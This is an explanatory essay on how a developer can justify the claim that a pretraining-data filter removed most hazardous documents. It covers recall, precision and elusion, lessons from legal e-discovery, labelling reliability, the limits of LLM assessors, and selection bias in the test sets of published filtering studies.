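# How to justify a claim that most of a model's hazardous training data has been found

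## What it means to have found most of the hazardous data

Developers train large language models on a corpus of documents, often hundreds of millions or more, gathered mostly from the web. A small share of those documents may contain information the developer does not want the model to learn, such as how to make a biological or chemical weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, which is a weakness of safeguards added after training. This is the reason for data filtering, in which the developer searches the corpus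 for hazardous documents and removes them before training begins.

Suppose a developer's filter has removed ten million documents from the training data. The developer can count these documents and read some of them, but that does not show how many hazardous documents the filter missed, because the missed ones are among the hundreds of millions that nobody looked at.

### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one design in detail. The team wanted to remove text on certain dual-use topics in biology from a corpus of about 410 million documents. That is too many for people to read, so they started with a keyword filter, which takes little compute. They used a language model to extract specialist terms from some 15,000 scientific papers that experts had already assigned to the target topics, then trimmed the list to 6,178 terms. About 92% of documents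 contained fewer than two of these terms and went into the training data without further checks. A classifier, in this case a small language model trained on labelled examples of wanted and unwanted text, scored the rest in chunks, and the team removed any document with at least one chunk above a set threshold. In some runs they skipped the classifier and removed every document that contained two or more of the terms.

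The developer chooses the threshold. The two-step filter removed 4.96% of the documents meant for the last stage of training when the threshold was 0.0105, compared with 2.02% when it was 0.5. A lower threshold catches more hazardous documents but also removes more harmless ones. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic settled on a classifier that scored every document in the corpus, with no keyword step, and tuned its threshold to balance safety against usefulness.

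### Recall, precision, prevalence and elusion

Any filter splits the corpus into a flagged set, which the developer removes, and an unflagged set, which goes into training. Each set contains some documents that meet the developer's written definition of hazardous and some that do not, so there are four groups in all. The running example below is an invented corpus of one billion documents, 100,000 of them hazardous.

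| | Hazardous | Not hazardous | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 98,000 | 9,902,000 | 10,000,000 |
| **Unflagged** | 2,000 | 989,998,000 | 990,000,000 |

Four ratios describe the result. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) gives the formulas for recall, precision and elusion, which are standard in document retrieval.

- *Recall* is the share of all hazardous documents that the filter flagged: 98,000 / 100,000, or 98%.
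- *Precision* is the share of flagged documents that are in fact hazardous: 98,000 / 10,000,000, or about 1%.
- *Prevalence* is the share of the whole corpus that is hazardous: 100,000 / 1,000,000,000, or one document in 10,000.
- *Elusion* is the share of the unflagged set that is hazardous: 2,000 / 990,000,000, or about 2 per million.

A precision as low as 1% may be acceptable here because the developer loses only 1% of the corpus. Recall measures the share of hazardous documents that were found, and therefore how many were missed.

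The developer, however, never sees this full table. It knows the right-hand column, because a computer can count flagged and unflagged documents. It can estimate the top row fairly easily by having a person read 1,000 random flagged documents, about ten of which will be hazardous, and scaling up. Sampling 1,000 documents doesn't work for the bottom row, because a random sample of that size from the unflagged set would almost certainly contain no hazardous documents, and would very probably contain none even if the filter had missed far more of them.

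Suppose the filter has a blind spot, and the unflagged set holds 200,000 hazardous documents instead of the 2,000 in the table. The flagged set is unchanged, but recall falls from 98% to 33%, because the filter has found only 98,000 of 298,000 hazardous documents. Elusion, the hazardous share of the unflagged set, is still only about 200 per million. Low elusion therefore doesn't show that recall is high. To get from elusion to recall, the developer has to multiply elusion by the size of the unflagged set, which gives the number of hazardous documents missed, and compare that with the number found.

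It is easy to check only the data that a classifier flagged. Chen and colleagues, for instance, read samples of what their classifier had flagged and found that the samples matched the material they wanted to remove. That is good evidence about precision, but it doesn't show how much hazardous data the classifier missed.

### The same problem in lawsuits

Lawyers have worked with an unknown bottom row for decades. In the United States and several other countries, each party to a lawsuit must search its own files and hand over the relevant documents, except legally protected ones such as confidential legal advice. This process is called discovery, or electronic discovery when the files are digital. The opponent sees only the documents it receives, and it has reason to suspect that some are missing. In US federal courts, the searching side must have made a "reasonable inquiry". The Federal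 Judicial Center's *Technology-Assisted Review for Discovery Requests* (2017), a pocket guide for judges, discusses when a software-aided search may meet that standard.

Reviewers can read every document only in the smallest legal cases. Grossman and Cormack explain in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (2020) that the traditional shortcut was keyword culling, in which reviewers read only documents that matched a list of search terms and the party presumed that the rest contained nothing of interest. Lawyers call this unflagged set the "null set".

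Technology-assisted review has since replaced much of this. Software learns from human reviewers' decisions and then classifies documents no one has read. This kind of review has two forms, which Lewis and colleagues call two-phase and one-phase.

In a two-phase review, people first label a limited number of documents, typically several thousand, and the software may select those whose labels should improve the model most. When further labels stop improving the model, training ends and the software classifies everything else. Reviewers then read the documents marked as relevant, or the party hands them over unread. In a one-phase review, the software starts from one or more relevant documents and ranks the collection. Reviewers read from the top, and the software uses their decisions to update the model and rank the remaining documents again. This continues until the top of the ranking yields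 very little that is relevant and nothing that is new or important. Grossman and Cormack consider this continuous method the most effective when people will read every document before handing it over. They also hold the trademark on its best-known name, "Continuous Active Learning".

A training-data filter resembles the two-phase form. The developer trains a classifier, fixes a threshold and runs the classifier over the corpus, and nobody reads the ten million flagged documents one by one. In a lawsuit, reviewers who read the flagged set can remove irrelevant documents. A filter has no such correction, so the harmless documents it flags are lost to training. In both settings, checking the flagged set cannot recover documents that the software failed to flag.

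Recall also has to cover every step of the search. Grossman and Cormack work through a case in which keywords match 85% of the relevant documents, the software picks out 85% of those, and reviewers correctly recognise 85% of what reaches them. The search as a whole finds only 61% of the relevant documents, because the three rates multiply. The same is true of a filter with a keyword list followed by a classifier, because the classifier never sees the hazardous documents that the list missed. To reach the 98% in the running example, the list would have to catch about 99% of the hazardous documents and the classifier about 99% of those.

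### What happened when researchers checked

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) is the classic demonstration that searchers can be badly wrong about their own recall. Blair and Maron studied the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. The defence had put just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, into an IBM full-text search system.

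The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case and the system turned each request into queries, ran them, and sent the results to the lawyer, who rated every document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. The lawyer could ask for any number of further rounds. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, which meant believing that the search had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers had set that figure as essential to the defence.

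Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a simple random sample would have had to be unmanageably large. They instead drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved files that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing whether they were looking at a sample or the results of their own search. The researchers measured 40 of the requests this way and used the other 11 to check their method.

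Average recall was 20%, ranging from 2.8% for the worst search to 78.7% for the best. The researchers sampled only part of the unretrieved files, so any relevant documents elsewhere went uncounted. Sampling error aside, true recall can only have been lower than these figures. Precision averaged 79%.

Much of the shortfall arose because relevant documents used different words from the queries. The lawyers searched for the accident using the word "accident" and the relevant names. Other documents called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", often without names, and people who might have been to blame were the most likely to write that way. The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the searchers used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more words and phrases that retrieved further relevant documents.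 The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing the changing names of one technical device through the files, and stopped because they ran out of time.

Blair and Maron argue that the lawyers did not notice how much the search had missed because they saw only the documents it retrieved. About four in five of those were relevant, so the search looked excellent to them. Grossman and Cormack list mistaking precision for recall among the lessons of the study, but the direct evidence that the lawyers made this mistake is weaker. Blair and Maron tested the idea by looking at requests where the lawyer had accepted the first set of results. Average precision for those requests was 85.4%, compared with 79% overall, and the difference was not statistically significant.

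The 20% figure should not be applied to training data. The paralegals had to keep their results short enough for a lawyer to read, and some single terms brought up more than 10,000 documents. They therefore often required four or five terms to appear together, and each extra term excluded more relevant documents. A filter that flags any document containing two of 6,000 terms does not have this constraint. Recall also varied in later trials of keyword searches: Grossman and Cormack cite averages of 57%, 22% and 24% in three successive years of tests that a US government institute organised. The risk of overestimating recall does carry over to training data. The searchers knew their case intimately and could revise their searches as often as they wished, yet they could not tell from the results that most of the relevant documents were missing. Grossman and Cormack also cite an experiment in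 which most participants thought they had found between 51% and 60% of the relevant documents, when average recall was 7%.

### Two claims that need different evidence

A developer who says "we found most of the hazardous data" may be making either of two claims. The document claim is that the developer found most of the documents that meet its definition of hazardous. This claim is about recall, and the developer could establish it without training a model, by having people judge a sample of the unflagged set against the definition. The capability claim is that the developer found most of the data that taught the model the hazardous capability, or would have taught it. This claim is about cause and effect, so reading documents cannot settle it.

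The claims would be equivalent if models learned hazardous material only from hazardous documents, and in proportion to the number of those documents, but there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

Models can learn from short passages in documents that are about something else. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from occasional French phrases in the English pages it was trained on. A definition written for whole documents would probably not have counted those pages as French.

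Models can also sometimes infer a fact that no document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes models that were trained only on the outcomes of individual coin flips and could then state whether the coin was biased. A filter could therefore reach 100% recall on documents that state a fact and still leave hints from which a model might infer it. This kind of inference was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex patterns, so the result does not show that filtering is futile.

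*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) provides more direct evidence by tracing a model's answers back to its training data. It found that the documents that state a fact are not entirely the same as the documents that influence what an 8-billion-parameter model predicts about it. The tracing method may explain part of the mismatch. The overlap also grew as models improved, so the two claims may differ less for a strong model than for a weak one.

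Finding most of the hazardous data may not be enough to keep a model from learning what it contains. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish by filtering the training data. They varied the share of Spanish text that the filter missed (one minus recall), and the benefit of filtering fell quickly when the filter missed even a little. In the running example, the document claim could be true at 98% recall, yet the 2,000 missed documents could still teach the model much of what the developer wanted to keep out.

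Conversely, a small model may fail every test of hazardous knowledge even though the filter missed half the hazardous documents, because the model is too small to learn much from them. If the developer later trains a larger model on the same corpus, the test result may change even though recall stays the same.

Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributes to what a model does. Chen and colleagues suggest, as future work, that these functions might identify the documents that contribute to a hazardous capability, whether or not a classifier would flag them. Their own evidence that filtering reduced the capability came from training pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and comparing their answers to test questions.

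## Deciding what counts as hazardous and checking the labels

A developer cannot calculate recall until it has written down what "hazardous" means. Two developers who run the same filter over the same corpus can report different recall if they count different documents as hazardous.

### What the definition has to settle

Rathi and Radford had to set this kind of boundary. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to keep medical knowledge out of smaller ones. Their definition of medical text included symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but excluded epidemiology, psychiatry and health policy, so an article about treating an infection counted as medical but one about how the infection spread through a city did not. Many web pages cover both, and each assessor will make up their own rule for those pages if the definition doesn't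 include one.

Rathi and Radford based their definition mostly on the topics of the medical exams they later gave their models. O'Brien and colleagues similarly targeted the biology covered by a public multiple-choice test, and relied on expert labels that came with it. Basing the definition on a test makes an experiment easy to score, but the definition then covers only what the test's writers thought to ask. The test O'Brien and colleagues used is also limited to knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself, so a developer worried about the threats themselves would need a different definition.

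The definition of hazardous can cover a whole topic or only usable detail. A news report about a chemical attack is on the topic but doesn't explain how to carry one out. Assessors recognise a topic more easily than usable detail, but defining hazardous by topic also adds many documents that are easy for the filter to find. Suppose the 100,000 hazardous documents in the running example are all those on the topic, and only 4,000 contain usable detail. The filter found 98,000, so its recall is 98%. If 1,000 of the 2,000 missed documents contain usable detail, the filter found only 3,000 of those 4,000, and its recall for the material that matters most is 75%. A developer can remove the whole topic and report recall for usable detail separately.

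Dual-use material, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, is harder to classify. Rathi and Radford concede that filtering it is difficult to get right, and suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one, but somebody still has to decide what the public version leaves out. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much. One way to handle such material when measuring recall is to give assessors a third label, "borderline", and compute recall twice, counting the borderline documents first as hazardous and then as harmless. If the two figures are far apart, the claim depends heavily on how those documents are counted.

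The definition should also list the languages it covers, and the developer needs assessors who can read them. If a tenth of the hazardous documents in a multilingual corpus are not in English and the filter finds none of them, 98% recall in English is only 88% overall. This was hardly an issue for O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered an English-language corpus.

### Documents, passages and tokens

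An otherwise harmless document can contain one hazardous paragraph. In another invented corpus, 100,000 documents deal mainly with hazardous material and contain 20 hazardous paragraphs each, and 50,000 are harmless except for one hazardous paragraph each. The filter finds 98,000 of the first group and 5,000 of the second.

| What the developer counts | Found | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents mainly about hazardous material | 98,000 | 100,000 | 98% |
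| Documents with at least one hazardous paragraph | 103,000 | 150,000 | 69% |
| Hazardous paragraphs | 1,965,000 | 2,050,000 | 96% |

All three figures are correct. The paragraph count looks good because long, obviously hazardous documents account for most of it, but 45,000 documents with a hazardous paragraph in otherwise harmless text still go into training.

Real corpora show the same effect. Rathi and Radford built one classifier for whole documents and another for tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. In their corpus of educational web pages, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical. Its recall was therefore at most 23% (18/77) if one medical token is enough to make a document medical, and at most 49% (18/37) if more than a tenth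 of the tokens must be medical. About half the tokens in the documents it marked were not medical, so removing whole documents also removed a lot of harmless text.

The filter can remove a different unit of text from the one assessors judge. O'Brien and colleagues scored chunks and removed documents. Rathi and Radford also tried removing single tokens, which did less damage to neighbouring knowledge. For human assessors, the passage is probably the most reliable unit. In *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence*, Roegiest and McNulty (2019) had nine lawyers look for five topics in 50 contracts. The lawyers agreed on the general location of relevant material more often than assessors in other studies had, but did not fully agree on where it began and ended. The developer can therefore count a document as hazardous if it contains at least one hazardous passage, even if assessors disagree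 about the passage's exact boundaries.

### How often trained reviewers disagree

Even with a written definition, two people will label some documents differently. Researchers often measure agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents that both assessors marked as relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) collects earlier measurements. Ellen Voorhees compared three sets of judgments by professional search experts on more than 13,000 documents, and the overlap between pairs was 42% to 49%. Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot asked two professional teams to review 5,000 documents from a US merger investigation. The teams' overlap was 28% with each other and about 16% with the original lawyers' selection.

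Overlap ignores the documents that both sides call irrelevant, so it is lower than the overall rate of agreement, which was 70% for the two merger teams. But recall concerns only the relevant documents, and disagreement about which ones are relevant can change it a great deal. The first team's recall was 77% when a senior lawyer settled the disputes between the teams, but 49% when measured against the original lawyers' selection. Some of this gap arises because the senior lawyer reviewed only the disputes, so every label on which the teams agreed was counted as correct, which raised the measured recall of both.

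Grossman and Cormack's own evidence comes from the 2009 TREC Legal Track, part of a series of search trials run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams searched 836,165 e-mails and attachments from the energy company Enron for documents that answered mock legal requests. Law students or professional reviewers labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. The teams could appeal against these labels to a senior lawyer, the Topic Authority, whose decision was final. The corrected labels then served as the standard for judging both the teams and the original reviewers.

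On the five requests in the article, the reviewers found an average of 59.3% of the relevant documents, ranging from 25% to 80%. Technology-assisted searches by the University of Waterloo and the search firm H5 found 76.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The searches did have significantly higher precision, at 84.7% compared with 31.7% for the reviewers. Cormack had worked on the Waterloo searches, and the article covers only the two teams out of eleven that seemed most likely to beat manual review. It therefore shows that good software can do at least as well as people who read everything, but not how often it does. The reviewers' result matters more here, because a developer who checks a filter usually treats human labels as the truth.

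Most of the reviewers' misses seem to have been mistakes rather than differences of opinion. Grossman and Cormack reread 211 relevant documents that reviewers had missed on two requests. They classed 65% as plain errors, such as marking a message about unpaid fantasy-football dues as irrelevant to a request about football. Another 31% came from misreading the guidelines, and only 4% were open to reasonable dispute. *Inconsistent Responsiveness* (2012) argues more generally that people can disagree about something without it being a matter of opinion. Grossman and Cormack sorted the misses themselves, knowing that the Topic Authority had already ruled the documents relevant, so the errors may have looked plainer to them than they were. Still, if the split is roughly right, a second reading would catch many of the misses.

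Reviewers of unflagged training data could easily do worse. The TREC samples contained a higher share of relevant documents than the whole collection, and Grossman and Cormack suspect that boredom and fatigue would lead reviewers to miss more when relevant documents are rarer. In the running example, a reviewer of the unflagged set would read about half a million documents for each hazardous one.

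### Language models as assessors

The Waterloo team reviewed about 20 e-mails a minute at its fastest. At that speed, one million documents would take more than 800 hours, and technical text takes longer to judge. Developers therefore have good reason to use a language model for the first review. O'Brien and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to label about 75,000 web documents for training and testing their classifier.

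Two numbers describe an assessor's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of hazardous documents it marks as hazardous, and *specificity* is the share of harmless documents it marks as harmless. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows why nobody should report a model's raw count as the true count. The raw count is too high when the thing being counted is rare, because false alarms outnumber misses, and too low when it is common. The two errors cancel only when the true share equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity).

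For an assessor with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, that point is close to 1%. The flagged set in the running example happens to contain about that share of hazardous documents, so the assessor's raw count for it would be almost exactly right. For the unflagged set, the same assessor's raw count would be about 500 times too high.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, mark two smaller models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler scored each assessor with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. J ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 in mathematics and from 0.09 to 0.53 in biology. Marking exam answers differs from comparing a document with a written definition, and stronger models may do much better at both. But Gemma's J in biology was 0.18 on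 one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's, so an assessor's accuracy on one batch of text is weak evidence about its accuracy on another.

J also gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which matters when hazardous documents are rare. An assessor with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity has the same J as one with the two figures swapped. On a million harmless documents, the first raises 1,000 false alarms and the second raises 100,000.

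### The standard correction, and where it fails

Rogan and Gladen published the usual correction in 1978, for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The share of documents that an assessor marks as hazardous has two parts, the correct marks and the false alarms:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives their formula:

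true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the developer draws 1 million documents from the unflagged set, and about 2 of them are hazardous. An assessor with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity will mark about 1,002 documents, of which an average of 1.8 are hazardous and 1,000 are false alarms. If the developer scaled this count up to all 990 million unflagged documents without correcting for the assessor's errors, it would conclude that the filter had missed about 992,000 hazardous documents and that its recall was 9%, when the true recall is 98%.

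With exact values for sensitivity and specificity, the formula turns the expected count of 1,002 back into 2, but nobody has exact values. If specificity is really 99.89% and the developer enters 99.90%, the formula gives about 113 hazardous documents per million, and recall appears to be 47%. If specificity is really 99.91% and the developer still enters 99.90%, the formula gives a negative number. Even with exact values, random variation would hide the 2 hazardous documents, because the number of false alarms would vary between roughly 940 and 1,060 from one sample to the next.

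The developer can estimate specificity by running the assessor on harmless documents that people have already labelled. Estimating it to within 2 per million would require about a billion of these documents, as many as the whole corpus holds. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labelled items bring the uncertainty in a model's score below ten percentage points. That precision is useful for grading a chatbot, but ten percentage points of the unflagged set is 99 million documents.

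The correction also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the sample as in the labelled data. Lee and colleagues note that the formula still works if the proportion of hazardous documents changes, as long as those two rates do not. Fiedler tested what happens when the rates do change by reusing one model's calibration for another. In one subject, the corrected comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. A developer would have this problem if it calibrated its assessor on flagged documents, because the hazardous documents that the filter missed look different from those it flagged. Lee and colleagues also treat the human labels as correct, so their method cannot remove human labelling errors.

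### Why every positive needs a second look

The developer can avoid most of this trouble by having experts read every document that the model marked. Reading about 1,002 documents at five minutes each would take some 84 hours. The estimate would no longer depend on the model's specificity, because the experts would discard the false alarms.

If the experts have 99% specificity, they would wrongly confirm about ten of the thousand false alarms, and recall would appear to be 89%. The dozen or so confirmed documents are therefore worth another independent reading, which takes little effort. First-pass reviewers often make this kind of error. In the 2009 TREC trials, they marked 5,386 sampled documents as relevant, and senior lawyers overturned 1,552 of those labels, although the lawyers ruled only on labels that teams had appealed.

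Missed positives are harder to correct because they are scattered among the roughly 999,000 documents that the model labeled harmless. Checking a random 10,000 of these would almost certainly turn up nothing, whether the model's sensitivity was 90% or 30%. The developer has to measure sensitivity on documents already known to be hazardous, then divide the confirmed count by that sensitivity. If the model catches only 30% of the kind of document that the filter missed, each confirmed document represents more than three hazardous ones. The known documents should therefore come from a source other than the filter's results, such as experts' searches with different vocabulary.

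### Controls on the labelling

In blind labelling, the assessor does not know which set a document came from. The developer shuffles sampled unflagged documents with flagged and known hazardous ones, and removes classifier scores and keyword highlighting. An assessor who knew that a batch was unflagged would expect to find nothing hazardous in it, and one who worked for the developer might hope to find nothing. Blair and Maron used blind samples to check the lawyers in their study, and some US courts have since ordered blind samples. The known hazardous documents are also used to measure the assessor's sensitivity. If an assessor catches 45 of 50, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 78% to 97%.

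Double labelling means that two assessors judge each document independently. If each has 90% sensitivity and their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 1% of the hazardous documents, but experts have twice as many false alarms to read. Errors are seldom unrelated, though. O'Brien and colleagues used the same Llama model to extract their keywords and to label web documents. That was a reasonable way to save effort when building a filter, but a model that helped build a filter is a poor choice for checking it, since it may miss the same documents the filter does.

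The TREC Legal Track's *Interactive Task Guidelines* gave each topic a single Topic Authority, who clarified the definition, guided the assessors and made the final ruling when they disagreed. Having one person decide makes the labels consistent, but that person's misreadings can then affect every label. In the merger study, the senior lawyer ruled without knowing what the original review had decided about each document. A developer can likewise hide earlier labels from the person who makes the final rulings.

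The definition will change as people work with it, because real documents raise cases that nobody foresaw. The developer should make these changes during trial rounds and freeze the wording before it draws the final sample, because after that a small edit can change the result. In a sample of 1 million, each confirmed document represents 990 missed ones, or about one percentage point of recall. A developer that finds five can raise its recall from 95% to 98% by deciding that three of them were borderline. If the definition needs to change after the final sample is drawn, the developer has to relabel the flagged sample too, since recall depends on both sets.

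## Why a filter's test score does not show how much it missed

A developer with a written definition and reliable labels can test its filter. Developers usually set aside some labelled documents while building the filter, then run the finished filter on this test set and measure its recall, the share of the hazardous documents it flags. This is a fair estimate of recall on the corpus only if the hazardous documents in the test set are like those in the corpus. Two filters that researchers published in August 2025 show how these documents can differ.

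### Where a recall of 98% came from

O'Brien and colleagues report that their list of 6,178 keywords flagged 98% of the target documents in their test set. They infer that the list probably catches the vast majority of such documents. The test set's target documents came from three places:

| Target documents | Number | Where the team got them |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 2,444 | Experts had already assigned them to the target topics |
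| Rewrites of those papers | 7,338 | A language model rewrote each paper as a lecture, an exam and an article |
| Web documents | 1,027 | A language model picked them out from web documents that the list had flagged |

The team first ran the test on the papers and rewrites, where recall was 98.02% and precision was 58%. When they included the web documents, recall was 98.21% and precision was 44%.

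The papers belong to the same expert-selected collection as the 15,231 papers that supplied the keywords. The team kept the two groups apart, so the result shows that the keyword list works on new papers. It is much weaker evidence that the list works on other kinds of writing. The team looked for terms that were unlikely to appear in general text and dropped those that appeared too often in ordinary biology papers. This reduces false alarms, but a web page that explains the same material in everyday words may contain none of the terms. The lawyers who searched for "accident" had a similar problem.

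O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that their labelled documents were almost all scientific papers, and that a classifier trained on papers might struggle with relevant knowledge in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. To counter this, they used the rewrites and the web documents, and added documents on other subjects, such as economics, physics and law, as examples of harmless text. The harmless documents help to reveal false alarms, but they cannot reveal misses, because none of them is a target document.

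The rewrites make up three-quarters of the target documents in the first test. The team kept all versions of a paper on the same side of the split, so the test contained no rewrites of papers used to build the filter. But they instructed the model to keep all technical terminology in the lecture version and to test technical knowledge unique to the paper in the exam, so the rewrites changed the format much more than the vocabulary. They are a reasonable test for a classifier, which can respond to style and sentence structure, but an easy one for a keyword list.

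### Why the web documents could not lower the score

The web documents come from the corpus itself, but they don't show how much the keyword list missed, because the team gave the Llama model only documents that the list had already flagged. For example, a web page that describes target material in everyday language and contains only one of the 6,178 terms could have been left out.

1. The list flags a document only if it contains at least two terms, so it does not flag this page.
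2. Llama labelled only flagged web pages, so this page never gets a label.
3. The test set contains only labelled documents, so the page cannot be in it.
4. The team calculated recall from the test set alone, so the page counts neither as found nor as missed.

The corpus could hold a hundred such pages or ten million, and the measured recall would still be 98.21%.

The list flagged every web document in the test set, whether on target or not, because the team had included only web documents that the list had flagged. The published figures support this. Recall was 98.02% on the 9,782 papers and rewrites and 98.21% on all 10,809 target documents, and both figures work out to 194 misses. The 1,027 target web documents therefore added no misses, and recall rose only because the total grew. The precision figures imply about 6,600 more false alarms in the second test than in the first, close to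 the 6,637 harmless web documents the team had added.

This is selection bias, because the way the sample was chosen affects the quantity it is supposed to measure. A rough calculation from the same labels shows how much recall could depend on the unflagged pages. Llama labeled 8,538 of 74,865 flagged web documents as on target, or about 11%. If that share is typical and the labels are right, about 3.9 million of the 34.5 million documents that the list flagged in the main training corpus are on target. The list left about 375 million documents unflagged. The test set is equally consistent with one in 5,000 of those being on target, which would make recall on the corpus about 98%, and with one in 100, which would make it about 51%.

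O'Brien and colleagues say they did not measure how well their filters classified the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been very difficult. They also cite the filtered models' poor results on a test of the target knowledge as evidence of high recall, but those results are stronger evidence that the models lack the knowledge than that the filters found most of the hazardous documents.

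The labelled web documents are still useful for testing the filter's second stage, the classifier. It judges only documents that the list has flagged, so a sample of flagged documents is the right test for it. A developer should report the result as recall among flagged documents. *What Should We Remove?* (2026), a study of how to remove leaked benchmark questions from training data, reports its result this way, as "candidate-frame-only recall". The researchers could count only the leaks that their first search step had proposed, and they make no claim about recall on the whole corpus.

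*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also reports a recheck of samples of documents that a harmfulness classifier had scored 3 or higher, the level the team treated as harmful. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, the recheck confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign. The team concludes that the classifier's precision was low, and adds that the recheck did not measure how many harmful documents had scored below 3.

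### A high score on synthetic documents

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless half of the test set by answering chemistry and biology questions from a general knowledge test. A version of the same model that does not refuse harmful requests wrote the harmful half by answering questions from a public test of weapons-related knowledge.

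The team tried six classification methods. They included a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules about what to flag, and a simple classifier based on words and word pairs. Another method flagged a document if it was much more predictable to a model specialised in harmful text than to an ordinary model. The method that needed the least compute searched for a list of names. The team did not score it because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

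They scored the others by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. With an F1 of 0.96, recall could be anywhere from 92% to 100%, depending on precision. F1 also changes with the share of hazardous documents in the test set, because precision depends on that share. The filter in the running example flags 98% of hazardous documents and about 1% of harmless ones. Its F1 would be 0.985 on a test set that is half hazardous, but it is 0.02 on the full corpus, where one document in 10,000 is hazardous.

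Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used the small model for the main scan and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. Although Sonnet had the best test score, adding it slightly increased the trained model's harmful knowledge. The team calls this somewhat surprising and suggests that real training documents may differ from the synthetic ones used in the test (distribution shift). The synthetic documents were direct answers to exam questions, all written by one model, whereas real documents can be long, badly formatted or mostly about something else. The team also suggests that harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt, and that a model may learn the distinction better from labelled examples.

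Another possible reason is that if the second step rechecks only what the first step flagged, it cannot raise recall at a fixed first-step threshold, however good the second classifier is. The experiment did not measure recall on real documents, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. It does show that the classifier with the best score on synthetic documents does not necessarily improve the filter.

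Distribution shift can make a test score too low as well as too high. Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on two sets, one that was roughly three-quarters academic papers and one made up entirely of web pages from the corpus they were filtering. The token classifier's F1 was 0.856 on the mixed set and 0.894 on the web pages, and the document classifier's was 0.922 and 0.941. A developer therefore cannot correct for the shift by subtracting a few points from the score.

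### One filter, several recall figures

Suppose a filter catches 98% of hazardous documents written in technical language and 40% of those written in everyday language. Two developers each collect 1,000 hazardous documents to test it.

| Test set | Technical | Everyday | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 100 | 882 + 40 = 922 | 92% |
| B | 300 | 700 | 294 + 280 = 574 | 57% |

Neither developer has made a mistake in counting. Recall on any collection is an average of the recall for each kind of document, weighted by how common each kind is among the hazardous documents:

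recall = (technical share × 98%) + (everyday share × 40%)

If the developers knew the mix in the corpus, they could put it into this formula and get the same recall from either test set. With an even mix, for example, recall would be 69%. This corrects for distribution shift when only the mix differs. But usually nobody knows the mix, because learning it would require finding the everyday documents that the filter missed.

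Now suppose the first developer had taken the 100 everyday documents in test set A from documents the filter had already flagged. The filter would catch all 100, and measured recall would be 982 out of 1,000, or 98%. Reweighting could not correct this, because the developer could no longer measure the filter's 40% recall on everyday documents from the test set. The developer would put 100% into the formula instead, and giving everyday documents more weight would raise the estimate.

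### Test sets drawn from the corpus

At least one paper, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), avoided both problems by drawing its test set at random from the corpus before filtering. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text out of the same kind of educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used. They labelled 50,000 random documents with a language model, using the majority vote of five attempts on each, and split them into sets for training, choosing thresholds and testing. The test set therefore contained both documents the filter would leave and documents it would flag, in roughly the proportions found in the corpus.

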